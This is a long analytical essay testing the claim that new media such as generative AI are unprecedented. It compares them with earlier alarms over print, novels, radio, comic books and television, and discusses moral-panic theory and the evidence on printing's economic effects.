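# Is This Time Different? Judging New Communication Technologies Against Past Panics over Print, Radio and Television

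## What does the claim that this time is different say?

People tend to respond to new communication technologies, from the printing press to generative AI (software that produces text, images or speech on request), in two opposite ways. Some call the newest one unprecedented in scale and effect. Others answer that critics said the same of print, radio and television, and that society survived. Historians and social scientists have ways to test both views, but they have to test each one in parts because it combines several claims.

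Two complaints, ninety-one years apart, show the difficulty. Sidonie Matsner Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, wrote in *Radio and the Child* (1935) that radio left parents more helpless than films or comic strips had, since "no locks will keep this intruder out". In November 2026 Chelsea Redeker, a mother of two in Virginia, made a similar complaint about AI in *I gave my kids iPads with every safety setting turned on*. Her daughter, then about seven, was playing a marble game that Redeker had approved when an advertisement offered her an AI "friend" to talk to. Redeker refused the download, shut the tablets in a closet and later founded an online platform for parents. She writes that parental controls will "never be able to keep up with all the loopholes". The controls did hold the download for her approval that day, but they did not block the advertisement.

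Compared with the older complaint, the newer one sounds more like a habit of parents than a discovery about chatbots. Worry about radio has practically vanished, and Orben (2020) remarks in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* that many parents today would be delighted if radio drama replaced their children's phones. Pastimes once condemned as harmful also keep being defended against newer ones. Critics once accused radio of crowding out reading, but in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries novels were blamed for wasting young minds, according to *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*.

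Still, the resemblance is between complaints, and it doesn't establish what radio did or what an AI companion does. Gruenberg named the car, the telephone and the cheap paperback among earlier "invaders" of the home and expected families to find a place for radio too, but she added that the parallel did not make parents' worries or radio's capacity for harm less serious. Orben presents her as saying that radio was worse than any medium before it, but Gruenberg wrote only that parents were more helpless "in some respects". Her claim that radio was new in one way is separate from her claim that society would absorb it.

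### Four claims in one sentence

"This time is different" may mean that the new medium spreads faster, or reaches more people, than earlier ones did. Counting can largely settle this. Television would have qualified in its day, since more than half of American homes had a set by 1955, according to the media historian Mitchell Stephens (cited in Ortutay, 2018, *Before parental 'screen time' concerns*). But a medium can reach nearly everyone without changing them much.

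The claim may be that the medium does something no earlier medium did. Zach Rausch, chief researcher to the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, argues this way about social media. "Television didn't rewire our relationships with everybody," he told Greenfield (2024), in *Is teen social media use a crisis or moral panic?*. But whether a medium is new in this sense depends on how specifically it is described. Radio also provided a voice to keep a child company while the parents were busy, so a chatbot differs from it only under a more specific description, such as a voice that answers what the child has just told it. Anyone who claims novelty therefore has to name the new feature and explain why it should matter.

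A claim that a new medium changes people or institutions more than its predecessors did is harder to support, because it requires estimates of both the new medium's effect and the old one's. People in the debate usually supply only the first. Proof that social media harm teenagers would not show that they do more harm than television did, and the harm could be large even if it were no greater than television's.

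Another part of the claim is that society cannot adjust in time. Orben draws here on the philosopher David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted consequences become visible, so much else depends on it that control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow". Haidt makes a similar point about research in *Yes, Social Media Really Is Undermining Democracy*. A study takes a couple of years, reviews of many studies take five or more, and agreement among scholars sometimes takes decades, while the platforms go on changing. Redeker's story is a small test of this claim. In October 2026, about two years after her daughter saw the advertisement, New York enacted a law that, from 2027, will stop chatbots from suggesting to children that they are real people with emotions. Whether that is quick or slow depends on how much harm happens in the meantime, so supporting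 the claim about adjustment requires some estimate of the technology's effect.

In practice, some of the four can be true without the others. A medium might spread at record speed without doing anything new, or do something new that has trivial effects. A medium that spreads slowly and has modest effects could still spread faster than a legislature can respond.

### Alarm and effect

In their reply, sceptics also confuse how loudly people worried about a medium with how much change the medium caused. The two vary independently, and there is a plausible historical example of every combination.

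| | Large effect | Small effect |
|---|---|---|
| **High alarm** | Print, which preachers denounced and which helped to make modern nations | Violent video games, which critics blamed for real violence that decades of research could not pin on them |
| **Low alarm** | The telephone, which changed business and daily life with little public controversy | The LaserDisc, a home-video format of 1978 that sold modestly and worried hardly anyone |

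Print belongs in its cell on two different kinds of evidence. The evidence of alarm comes from documents such as an 1858 sermon, quoted in History News Network's *Worried About the Effect of Modern Technology on Kids?*, in which the Reverend Alfred Beach deplored cheap books as "a constant flood of poisonous matter". For evidence of the effect, *Everything happens so much* retells an argument by the scholar Benedict Anderson. He argued that printers exhausted the small market of Latin readers and turned to the much larger one of people who read only their own language, and that the novels and newspapers that followed allowed strangers to imagine themselves as one nation. Anderson's argument does not depend on whether Beach was right to worry about children.

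Showing that the reaction to a medium was a panic is different from showing that the medium changed little. To establish a panic, a historian compares the reaction (sermons, headlines, bills) with the evidence for the particular harm people alleged. Showing that a medium changed little requires comparing all the outcomes that matter, including those nobody thought to fear, with what would have happened without it. The classification of video games rests on only one outcome, violence, and doesn't cover how the games affected the way children spent their evenings.

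A moral panic is a surge of public concern in which people cast a group, practice or thing as a threat to society's values, out of proportion to the harm it does. The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term its standard use in 1972 with a study of the outcry over seaside scuffles between two English youth groups, the mods and the rockers. A technology panic is a period of intense public worry about one technology, usually about its effect on the young. If the technology is a medium, the panic is also a media panic. The American campaign against comic books in the 1950s is an example. Only the definition of a moral panic requires disproportion, meaning that the alleged harm exceeds what the evidence supports. A historian therefore has to judge the evidence on harm before calling something a moral panic, but not before calling it a technology panic.

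### Terms for measuring an effect

Every claim about a technology's effect compares what happened with what would have happened if the technology had not arrived, or had arrived later. This alternative is called the counterfactual. Redeker reports that after the tablets went into the closet, her children started playing outside, drawing and running around with the neighbours, but they also grew two years older. The counterfactual here is the same children at their present age, still using the tablets, and no one can observe it.

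Researchers normally address this problem with experiments, but Rausch points out that no one could ethically assign two groups of children to different kinds of childhood. The usual substitute is a natural experiment, a study that uses an accident of timing or geography to separate cause from coincidence. Suppose a hill blocks the television signal to one of two similar towns for four years. If reading falls in the town with the signal and holds steady in the other, that is much stronger evidence that television caused the decline than a fall in reading everywhere would be.

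A medium can displace other activities by taking time from them, whatever its content. An hour of opera on the radio would displace as much piano practice as an hour of *Buck Rogers*. The most common complaint Gruenberg collected was that radio cut into other activities, above all family conversation, and then reading and music practice.

Researchers commonly report the size of an effect in one of two units, and the same result can look serious in one and negligible in the other. One is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. If children who have a medium average 97 on an imaginary well-being scale with a standard deviation of 15, and children who lack it average 100, the effect is 3/15, or 0.2 standard deviations. The other is the share of variance explained, which is how much of the variation in all the children's scores is associated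 with whether they have the medium. For two groups of equal size and equal spread, an effect of *d* standard deviations explains a share of *d*²/(*d*² + 4). With *d* = 0.2, that is 0.04/4.04, or about 1 per cent.

A medium that explains only one per cent of the variance in scores can still greatly increase the number of children with very low scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the proportion of children below 70, who might be the ones who need help, rises from about 2.3 per cent without the medium to 3.6 per cent with it, an increase of more than half. Share of variance also misses the effect of a medium that every child has, because having it explains none of the differences between them, even if it has lowered every score.

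In arguments from history, a base rate is how often something turned out true across a set of comparable past cases. If critics had blamed twenty media for youth crime and research bore them out on two, the base rate would be 10 per cent. The set of cases is called the reference class, and the result depends heavily on which cases it includes. Gruenberg's list of invaders that frightened parents ran from films and comic strips to the automobile. Cars did go on to kill a great many children, so excluding them on the ground that they are not a medium makes the things parents feared look less harmful.

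### Who makes the claim, and what a mistake costs

Haidt is the best-known advocate of the claim as applied to social media. When an interviewer reminded him that people had survived radio and television, he replied, in WNYC Studios' *Jonathan Haidt on the Plague of Anxiety Affecting Young People*, that "this time is incredibly different". He has also acknowledged in print that he may have fallen for one more moral panic. His academic critics mostly dispute the claim about effect. Greenfield quotes the Oxford professor Andrew Przybylski, who asks for extraordinary evidence for an extraordinary claim, and Candice Odgers of the University of California, Irvine, who objects that research does not support Haidt's story. The History News Network essay disputes the novelty instead, arguing that parents today face no challenge "fundamentally different" from those of the past. Much of what the two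 sides say is compatible. Rausch could be right that social media reorganised friendship as television never did, even if Przybylski is right that nobody has shown large damage from it.

There is a similar dispute about generative AI. After 1,500 experts in a World Economic Forum survey ranked AI-powered falsehood among the gravest threats to humanity, Mchangama, who directs the free-speech organisation The Future of Free Speech, called the result an "elite panic" of the kind that recurs whenever new technology widens access to public debate. Mchangama and Kosseff (2026), in *Elite Panic and the Push to Regulate "Misinformation"*, add that European leaders' warnings of democratic catastrophe in 2024 did not come true. This is evidence against a forecast for one year, but weaker evidence about slower effects, which the forecast did not cover.

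Wrongly believing that a medium is different does harm in several ways. Techdirt's *Free Speech Experts* argues that a false alarm about social media draws attention away from poverty and closed youth services, and cuts off isolated teenagers from communities they rely on. It also cites a warning from Mchangama and Kosseff that Russia's 2012 internet blacklist law, which the state presented as child protection, laid the groundwork for broad censorship. The comic-book campaign is a milder precedent. By Orben's account, legislators restricted the comics, but adolescent aggression remained a problem. Techdirt goes too far, though, in asserting that every such panic looks ridiculous in the end, because it offers no count to support a base rate of 100 per cent.

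The opposite mistake, dismissing fears about a harmful medium as another panic like the one over radio, lets the harm continue while the medium becomes harder to change. Vivek Murthy, then US Surgeon General, had this in mind when he wrote in The New York Times (2024) that "there is no seatbelt for parents to click" on social media, and that no trusted expert had assured parents the platforms were safe. Hasty restrictions can also be hard to reverse. Redeker could have taken the tablets out of the closet the next morning, but a country that blocks pornography by age check, as Britain has tried to do, has to build databases of identities that Orben calls incredibly sensitive.

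Neither mistake depends entirely on whether the medium is unprecedented. Rausch observes that regulators pull ordinary consumer products that kill fifty children a year from sale, without anyone first asking whether the product is unprecedented.

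## Why do new media so often set off alarm?

Stanley Cohen's study of the mods and rockers traced how a moral panic develops, and media scholars later borrowed his account. He observed some of the clashes, interviewed leading campaigners and held group discussions to learn what the public thought. In his 1972 account, people begin to see a condition, a person or a group as a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in a stereotyped form, editors, bishops and politicians condemn it, and recognised experts offer a diagnosis and a cure. The authorities develop a new way of coping or, more often, resort to an existing one. The problem then goes away, drops out of public view or gets worse. Some panics are remembered only in folklore, while others lead to changes in the law.

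The sociologists Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in *Moral Panics*, define a panic by its features instead of its course. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, summarises the five features as concern about some reported conduct; hostility towards the people who supposedly engage in it (the "folk devils"); broad consensus that the threat is real; disproportion, meaning that people exaggerate the threat; and volatility, meaning that the alarm rises suddenly and can fade just as fast.

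A medium fits this list awkwardly, since hostility needs a person or group as its target. The media scholar Chas Critcher discusses this problem in a chapter of Nicholas and O'Malley's *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media*. He had tested Cohen's sequence on five episodes and found that a panic can occur without folk devils. In the alarms over the drug ecstasy and "video nasties", violent films on cassette, people feared the object itself.

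### Measuring disproportion

Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, defines disproportion as the gap between the harm a behaviour does and the fervour it provokes. But the two have different units, with harm counted in deaths and injuries and fervour in headlines and proposed laws, so nobody can subtract one from the other.

Comparing two threats can show that public concern is out of proportion, even if we don't know how much worry each death warrants. Goode and Ben-Yehuda repeat an example from the sociologist Barry Glassner, who found that "road rage" attracted more public concern in America than drunk driving did. Aggressive drivers killed a couple of dozen motorists a year, while roughly 16,000 people died in crashes linked to alcohol.

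Goode applies the same reasoning to LSD. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called it the greatest threat facing the country, more dangerous than the Vietnam War. Alcohol also causes delusions and harms unborn children, but it provoked no comparable outrage at the time. Goode also lists warning signs: atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes presented as typical, words such as "epidemic" and "plague", and bills that suspend constitutional guarantees. These signs are grounds for suspicion more than a measurement, because most of them concern how people talk, and people use some of the same words about real threats.

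The sociologists P. A. J. Waddington, in 1986, and Cornwell and Linders, in 2002, argued that the concept of moral panic fails because nobody can determine whether a fear is disproportionate. Goode replies that such critics contradict themselves when they call the fear of LSD a rational response to a real danger, since that judgement requires the comparison they say is impossible. He is right about the contradiction, but nobody can reach a verdict of disproportion until the real harm is known. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a report that LSD damaged chromosomes, and a detailed refutation did not appear until 1971. Goode thinks a reporter could have exposed the shoddy methods with one telephone call. He may be right, but a worried parent in 1968 could still point to a paper in a leading journal.

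Sceptics also misjudge these alarms. Garland recounts how Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to show that the outcry over child pornography on the internet was overblown. He found so much of it, and it was so much worse than he had imagined, that he tried to raise public concern instead.

Garland concludes that researchers can reach fairly solid conclusions when they measure conduct, damage or risk, but that they cannot say how morally grave something is without taking sides. Slačálek, in *Morální panika a její kritici*, a review of the debate, goes further and argues that science cannot judge whether a reaction is proportionate at all. Garland's distinction seems more useful for media. Whether horror comics made boys steal is a question of fact, but whether a ten-year-old should spend an afternoon looking at severed heads is partly a question of values.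 A historian who calls worry about the severed heads disproportionate is mostly expressing a personal preference.

### Who is panicking?

Garland also thinks the five marks leave out much of what makes a panic moral. People search their souls and treat the offending conduct as a symptom of something larger. After a series of teenage shootings in London in 2007, one opposition politician went from discussing the killings to discussing the nation's obesity, asthma and shortage of organ donors. Complaints about a new medium often widen in the same way, from a programme or a game to the state of the family.

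Garland also notes that outsiders apply the label "moral panic" selectively. Six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a journalist asked several experts on moral panics about the public reaction. They agreed that it fitted the model in most respects but declined to call it a moral panic. Garland attributes their reluctance mainly to respect for people's grief and fear. If he is right, the record of moral panics will over-represent alarms that scholars did not share.

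McRobbie and Thornton (1995), in *Rethinking 'Moral Panic' for Multi-Mediated Social Worlds*, object to treating society as a single person who suddenly takes fright. By the 1990s Britain had about thirty magazines that championed young people, along with pressure groups that could quickly give journalists a response, so the groups cast as folk devils could answer back. Some people even wanted a panic. In January 1988 London Records released an album of acid house, a new kind of dance music, with sleeve notes predicting that it would become one of the most controversial sounds of the year. The music press predicted tabloid outrage for months before it came in September. The government, the opposition and the police ignored the subject for as long as they could.

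Walsh (2020), in *Social media and moral panics*, doubts that more voices have made the public calmer. He argues that social media platforms favour posts that provoke strong emotion, and that hostility towards outsiders spreads especially well. Ordinary users can now also start a campaign without the help of an editor or a bishop. His article is exploratory, and neither he nor McRobbie and Thornton count panics before and after the number of voices grew, so it remains unclear whether panics have become more common. They do establish that alarm should not be attributed to "society" as a whole.

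### When the threat is a medium

Kirsten Drotner narrowed Cohen's idea to what she called a media panic. In the passage Critcher quotes, she gives it five characteristics. The media start and carry the discussion. The discussion is emotional and treats the medium as simply good or bad, usually bad. Adults conduct it, mainly about children and young people. Many of the leading voices have a professional stake, as librarians, critics or academics. Finally, the discussion unfolds like a story that often starts with a single case, leads to some public or professional intervention, and ends by appearing to settle the matter. Her main evidence comes from popular literature in the nineteenth century and film in the early twentieth.

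Drotner considers four explanations for why these episodes recur:

- Modern societies prize individual choice but also want people to behave alike, so cultural order always feels fragile.
- The young take to new media first, which threatens the cultural competence of their elders.
- Teachers, librarians and intellectuals defend their authority over what counts as good culture.
- Adults who talk of protecting children are mourning their own lost childhood.

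Researchers can check the explanations about generations and professions by looking at who complains and what they stand to lose, but the explanation about lost childhood is much harder to test. Garland reports the criminologist Paul Rock's complaint that scholars of panics often fail to show that the hidden anxieties they describe exist, or that these anxieties caused the outcry. Even people with something to lose can be correct, so a librarian with a stake in books may still be right about what children lose when they stop reading them.

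### Comic books and Orben's cycle

Drotner's account does little to explain why research so seldom calms anyone. Orben tries to explain this with a four-stage cycle involving politicians and scientists as well as frightened parents. Her scheme fits some parts of the American campaign against comic books but not others.

Orben calls the opening stage panic creation. It depends heavily on technological determinism, the view that technology is the main driver of social change and follows its own course. In a 1998 study she cites, 53 per cent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. People who think this way readily connect a new medium with whatever trend is troubling them. The connection is hard to refute because they can always reply that the damage will show later.

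The critic Raymond Williams took the opposite view in the 1970s. He argued that early television could have developed in several directions. Social arrangements made it a means of broadcasting to homes, and households settled for a worse picture than the technology could have given them. If Williams was right, people have more control over a medium than determinists suppose, though they may still use it to make something harmful.

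Comics alarmed few people at first. In May 1940 Sterling North warned in the *Chicago Daily News* that they acted on children like "a violent stimulant", but according to Goode and Ben-Yehuda, few people seemed to listen. After the war, children had more pocket money and comics became bloodier. By 1952 about twenty publishers were putting out 650 titles a month, and a third of all comics were horror. Adults were worried about juvenile delinquency, and in 1948 Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who worked with young offenders, told a convention of psychiatrists that comics produced delinquents. Some towns held public burnings of comics. Wertham set out his case in his 1954 book, *Seduction of the Innocent*, where he also argued that Batman and Robin lived out a homosexual fantasy and that Superman gave children the idea that they could fly.

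At the stage of political outsourcing, politicians take up the cause and look to science for the answer. Orben thinks they benefit because they appear as champions of children and can talk about a medium instead of poverty or bad schools. In 1954 a Senate subcommittee (Orben places it in the House) called Wertham to testify on comics and delinquency, and also questioned Bill Gaines, who published *Tales from the Crypt*. Senator Estes Kefauver held up a cover showing a man with a bloody axe and a woman's severed head, and asked whether Gaines considered it in good taste. Gaines said he did, for a horror comic, and explained that a cover in bad taste might show the head held higher, so that the blood could be seen dripping from it.

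Researchers then enter a stage that Orben calls wheel reinvention. She relies on Ellen Wartella and Byron Reeves, who argued in 1985 that researchers had asked much the same questions about one medium after another, in much the same order. Researchers first ask how the medium as a whole affects children in general. Later they ask which children it affects, then which content matters, and eventually whether troubled children seek out the medium as well as whether it troubles them. The Payne Fund studies of film, published in 1933, already examined how effects differed with age, sex and past experience. By 1941, the year the paediatrician Mary Preston likened young fans of radio crime to alcoholics, Herta Herzog was considering how age altered the effects of radio. In 1951 another researcher complained, "We seem to go through the same stages."

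Orben argues that researchers start over with each new medium because they lack theory. They organise their field around whichever medium worries people, so they have no general account of media to apply to the next one. Asking an old question again can be reasonable, since the answer may have changed. But researchers waste effort when they return each time to its crudest form, as Wertham did when he treated comics as if they were all alike and had a single effect.

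Wertham's evidence was faulty as well as his theory. Carol Tilley, a historian of comics and libraries, compared his book with his case notes after the Library of Congress opened his papers. In *Seducing the Innocent* (2012), she reported that he had manipulated, overstated and in places fabricated evidence, especially the evidence he attributed to his clinical work with young people. For instance, he presented two teenagers who were in a relationship with each other as one witness on Batman and Robin, merging their remarks. He left out their statement that they found Tarzan and another hero, the Sub-Mariner, more exciting. Tilley's work removes the main support for Wertham's claims, but it does not measure how comics affected their readers. That would require comparing readers with similar children who did not read comics.

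In the final stage, research comes too slowly to guide policy, and then a newer technology draws the public's attention and the cycle restarts. But with comics, nobody waited for the research. In 1954 the publishers adopted a code that restricted sex and violence and banned slang and criticism of religion. Many distributors refused any comic without the code's seal, and Gaines's company lost every series except *Mad*. Orben writes of restrictive legislation, but the American restrictions that Goode and Ben-Yehuda describe came mainly from this code. Britain did pass a law, in 1955, after a campaign that united churches, trade unions and the Communist Party. Goode and Ben-Yehuda maintain that nobody in the British campaign ever produced systematic evidence that horror comics had corrupted anyone. The furor died down within a few years.

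The comics campaign therefore matches the beginning and end of Orben's cycle better than the middle. Orben acknowledges that scientific commentators played only a small part in the panics over radio and comics, and that their role grew with television. Her cycle is also based on media that did cause panics, so it can describe how an alarm proceeds but not how often a new medium causes one.

### The feeling that things are getting worse

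Some of the alarm may have little to do with media. McRobbie and Thornton describe Geoffrey Pearson's history of hooliganism, which traces complaints about British youth back through time. Critics in each period looked back to a more disciplined generation, often about twenty years earlier, but Pearson found that generation's elders complaining of unruly children, weak parents and too much free time. In the 1930s, elders blamed Hollywood films.

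In *Kids these days*, Protzko and Schooler (2019) tested where this impression comes from. They ran five studies in which 3,458 American adults compared today's children with those of the past. On average, people saw a decline in respect for elders, in intelligence and in enjoyment of reading. People with authoritarian views were especially likely to think children had become less respectful, people who scored well on an intelligence test to think children had become less intelligent, and well-read people to think children enjoyed reading less. Part of the reason seems to be memory, since adults who love reading now tend to assume that the children they grew up with loved it too. In the last study, the researchers gave people false feedback about how well-read they were, and those who came to think they were less well-read also saw less of a decline in children.

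*The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) is a much larger study, drawing on surveys with more than 12 million respondents in total. People in at least 60 countries believed that morality was declining, and they had said so in polls for at least 70 years. Yet their reports of how people around them currently behaved hardly changed from decade to decade, although a real decline should have made those reports worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert propose that two biases combine to produce the belief. People hear more about bad conduct than good, which makes the present look bad, and bad memories lose their force faster than good ones, which makes the past look better than it was. As this explanation predicts, the sense of decline weakened or even reversed when respondents were asked about people they knew well or about the years before they were born.

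Protzko and Schooler's finding is a reason to discount an adult's unsupported impression that children were better before some device arrived, but it doesn't measure the device's effect. They compared adults with one another and did not check their impressions against records of how much children used to read. If reading for pleasure has fallen, their well-read participants were exaggerating a real decline. A bias that is always present also cannot explain why comics caused an uproar in 1954 but not in 1940.

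### Promises repeat as well

Enthusiasts for new media repeat earlier claims as much as critics do. Orben notes that when the internet spread, many commentators expected either a utopia of free information or a disaster for children, and that both camps assumed a technology affects everybody in the same way. This technological determinism supports optimism as well as alarm.

In *The Digital Revolution* (2023), the media historian Gabriele Balbi examines the hopeful view of new media. He treats the idea of a digital revolution as an ideology structured something like a religion, with gurus and heretics. Believers describe the revolution as disruptive, total, irresistible, tied to the future and permanent. The last two protect the belief, because a revolution that always lies partly ahead and never ends can't be shown to have failed. Balbi analyzes how people talk about digital technology and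 leaves open how much the technology has changed.

People who believe in communication revolutions usually cite Johannes Gutenberg's printing press as proof that they happen. Marshall McLuhan compared the electronic age with Gutenberg's in the 1960s, and later books include *From Gutenberg to Google* and *From Gutenberg to Zuckerberg*. The comparison is commercially useful because promising a new epoch attracts investors more easily than promising a gradual and uncertain change, and a famous name helps to sell a book. Even the historians Asa Briggs and Peter Burke, who warn that their story has "no clean break or zero point", subtitled their history of the media *From Gutenberg to the Internet*.

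Another version of the comparison presents the internet as a return to the way people communicated before print. The Danish scholar Lars Ole Sauerberg coined the phrase "Gutenberg parenthesis" for the idea that print was an interlude between two ages of fluid, speech-like communication. On this view, losing privacy online returns people to village life. But unlike a villager, who could watch most of the few hundred neighbours who watched her, someone whose photograph spreads online is exposed to strangers she will never identify.

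The main trouble with the printing press analogy is its vagueness. The historian Leo Marx pointed out that people use the word "technology" for both a device and everything that grows up around it. Besides engines, a railway needed track, telegraphs, large amounts of capital, a trained workforce and standard time zones. "The printing press" can likewise mean a machine in a workshop in Mainz, or that machine together with several centuries of booksellers, schools, censors and churches. Someone who says that AI or the internet is the new printing press hasn't made a claim anyone could check until they name a particular effect of printing and say how much of it was due to the machine and how long it took.

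## What was feared from print, and what did print do?

Johannes Gutenberg built the first European press to use movable type (reusable metal letters) in Mainz around 1450. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that by 1500 printers had set up presses in at least 205 cities and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. In a shorter account of the same research, Dittmar quotes the monk Werner Rolewinck, who in 1474 called printing "the art of arts, the science of sciences". Dittmar also writes that scribes, princes and the Church did not resist the new trade. The early complaints that writers repeat today came from individuals, some of whom were less hostile to printing than their reputations suggest.

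### Complaints about the press

In about 1473 Filippo de Strata, a cleric who copied books in Venice, appealed to the doge, the city's ruler, to curb the printers. He complained that they were ignorant foreigners who took work from respectable writers, and that they sold erotic Latin verse cheaply enough for boys to buy. He wrote that the pen was a virgin and the printing press a whore. As a copyist he had a professional stake, like the librarians and critics in Kirsten Drotner's account of media panics. The appeal failed, and Venice became the leading printing centre in Europe.

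Johannes Trithemius, abbot of the German monastery of Sponheim, wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492. He urged monks to keep copying by hand, partly because parchment would last a thousand years and a paper book perhaps two hundred. He valued copying mainly as a discipline that kept monks busy and devout. He also bought printed books and published several of his own, though people now joke that he was a hypocrite for having *In Praise of Scribes* printed in 1494. He was wrong about paper, since the British Library's catalogue of surviving books from before 1501 has nearly 28,000 entries, most of them for books on paper.

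Scholars complained more often about the number of books. The historian Ann Blair, author of *Too Much to Know* (2010), traces the phrase "confusing and harmful" to the preface of the Swiss naturalist Conrad Gessner's *Bibliotheca universalis* (1545). Gessner was describing an abundance of books, which he wanted kings and scholars to deal with. Popular articles claim he warned that too much information was "confusing and harmful" to the mind, but the damage to the mind is a modern addition. He also worried about losing books, as had happened when an Ottoman army sacked the royal library at Buda. His remedy was to catalogue every work he could trace in Latin, Greek and Hebrew.

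Blair also shows that the complaint about too many books is older than the press. Seneca thought in the first century that having many books was a distraction, and the thirteenth-century friar Vincent of Beauvais gave the number of books as his reason for compiling an encyclopaedia. Printing made the problem much larger. Fourie's *What is an Incunabulum?* puts output at about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years and almost 200 million in the next century, though some estimates for the first period are nearer eight million. In 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet feared that the growing mass of books would return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome. Readers coped with indexes, bibliographies, abridgements and systematic note-taking, some of which medieval scholars had already used.

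### Novels and the Werther suicides

By the eighteenth century, critics worried more about who read books than about how many there were. Samuel Johnson wrote in 1750 that novels were chiefly for "the young, the ignorant, and the idle", who took them as lessons in how to live. German critics of the 1780s and 1790s blamed *Lesesucht*, an addiction to reading, for idleness, ruined health and neglected households. In 1795 the bookseller Johann Georg Heinzmann called novel reading in Germany and the revolution in France the most remarkable phenomena the world had seen.

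The most famous accusation is that Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero shoots himself because he cannot have the woman he loves, led great numbers of young men across Europe to dress like him and then kill themselves. When Jan Thorson and Per-Arne Öberg reviewed the evidence in 2003, they found some signs of imitation but no good evidence of an epidemic. Nobody has reliable suicide figures for the German states of the 1770s, so we cannot compare the years before and after the book. Good sources do record a few deaths that people linked to the novel, including that of Christiane von Lassberg, who drowned herself in Weimar in 1778, reportedly with a copy in her pocket. They also confirm the fashion for Werther's blue coat and yellow waistcoat, and the alarm over the book, which Leipzig banned in 1775.

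In 1974, the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides in the United States rose after prominent newspaper stories about a suicide, and he named this the "Werther effect". His result makes it more believable that some readers copied Werther. But he studied news reports of real deaths in the twentieth century, so we cannot use his result to estimate how many suicides a novel caused in the eighteenth.

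No one tested the broader charge that novels made the young idle and immoral. Critics kept no record of who read what and how those readers turned out, and historians cannot now compile one.

### Did printing fix texts?

Historians who think print transformed Europe usually start from Elizabeth Eisenstein's *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Adrian Johns attacked its central argument in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), and he and Eisenstein debated it in print in 2002.

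Eisenstein's first premise is that copying by hand corrupted texts, because each scribe added errors to those of the last, whereas a press produced hundreds of copies with the same wording. Johns replies that early printed copies were far from identical. Printers corrected pages during a run and bound corrected and uncorrected sheets together, so copies of Shakespeare's First Folio of 1623 differ from one another. Even the letters varied at first, and Dittmar cites a computer analysis that found hundreds of versions of each letter in a papal decree Gutenberg printed in 1456. Eisenstein answered that she was comparing print with manuscripts and had never claimed that print was perfect. She pointed out that a printed list of errors is useful only if many readers' copies contain the same mistakes.

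Johns objects most strongly to her second premise, that readers in different places could rely on having the same text. Piracy was so common that an unauthorised edition of Luther's German Bible came out before the authorised one, and buyers often could not tell who had made a book. Pettegree's *Print and the Reformation* (2017) supports him, describing how printers in other towns copied the title-page designs that Lucas Cranach made for Luther's books, and how some falsely gave Wittenberg, where Luther lived, as the place of printing. Johns argues that people had to make print trustworthy, through guilds, registers, licences and the reputations of particular booksellers. German cities issued rules of this kind. Primary Sources on Copyright, an archive of historical documents, counts at least 24 printers' ordinances in the self-governing imperial cities after Basel's of 1553, many with provisions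 on reprinting.

Eisenstein argues from these premises that knowledge could now accumulate. The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe could compare printed tables based on Ptolemy with tables based on Copernicus, and see that both disagreed with what he observed in the sky. Johns uses Tycho to make the opposite point. Tycho installed a press and a paper mill on his own island to control how his books were printed and who received them. He would hardly have needed to if print alone made a text reliable.

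Eisenstein concludes that print changed religion and science by making texts fixed. Johns thinks people achieved that fixity over generations, and that the same machine might have supported a different culture under other institutions. He has the better evidence on the first century of printing. But print could have changed a great deal by making books cheap and plentiful, even if it didn't fix texts. In a summary of their research for the LSE, Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold report that book prices fell by 2.4 per cent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg. Italian universities also began paying professors much more after printing arrived, with the largest rises in subjects such as anatomy and astronomy. That fits Eisenstein's view that print mattered to science, though a comparison with similar universities that printing had not reached would be stronger evidence.

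### Presses and the growth of cities

The economic historian Gregory Clark found no rise in national productivity as printing presses spread, and the usual explanation is that the book trade was too small to affect the national figure. Dittmar looked for an effect in individual cities instead. Few records of city incomes survive, so he used population, which historians treat as a fair sign of a city's prosperity.

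Cities with a press by 1500 grew about 20 percentage points more over the next century than cities without one. Printers preferred large towns, so Dittmar also compared cities in the same country while allowing for size, ports, universities and other advantages. The gap was then 0.19 in the natural logarithm of population, or about 21 per cent. The same cities had shown no clear growth advantage between 1400 and 1500.

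Printers might still have picked towns that were about to boom. To deal with this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affected whether a city got a press but, he argued, had no other bearing on its growth. The alloy for casting type was a trade secret, and most early printers had trained under Gutenberg and his partners or under their former apprentices. Towns near Mainz were therefore likelier to get a press early. If that was the only way in which nearness to Mainz helped them grow, the effect of a press is the effect of distance on growth divided by the effect of distance on getting a press:

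−0.03 / −0.06 = 0.5

The unrounded estimate is 0.58 log points, or about 78 per cent more growth in a century. It is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from roughly 0.01 to 1.15 log points. Dittmar concludes that printing accounted for between 18 and 68 per cent of European city growth in the sixteenth century.

Distance from Mainz is a questionable instrument. Dittmar reports no significant link between distance and growth in the century before printing, but his estimate for that century, −0.05, is larger in magnitude than the −0.03 he found afterwards, and is insignificant only because it is less precise. An earlier version, which compared cities within countries, pointed the other way. Zhao (2023) objects in *Rethinking "Distance From"* that by 1480 more than 120 cities in what are now twelve countries already had presses, so distance from Mainz can hardly have determined which cities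 had one by 1500.

Zhao also simulated an innovation spreading from one random point on a map, then tested whether distance from a second, irrelevant point seemed to explain the spread. That distance was statistically significant in about 94 per cent of trials. Dittmar, however, tried distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg in place of Mainz, and none gave a significant effect of printing on growth. This makes it less likely that his result is purely an accident of geography, though it doesn't answer Zhao's historical objection.

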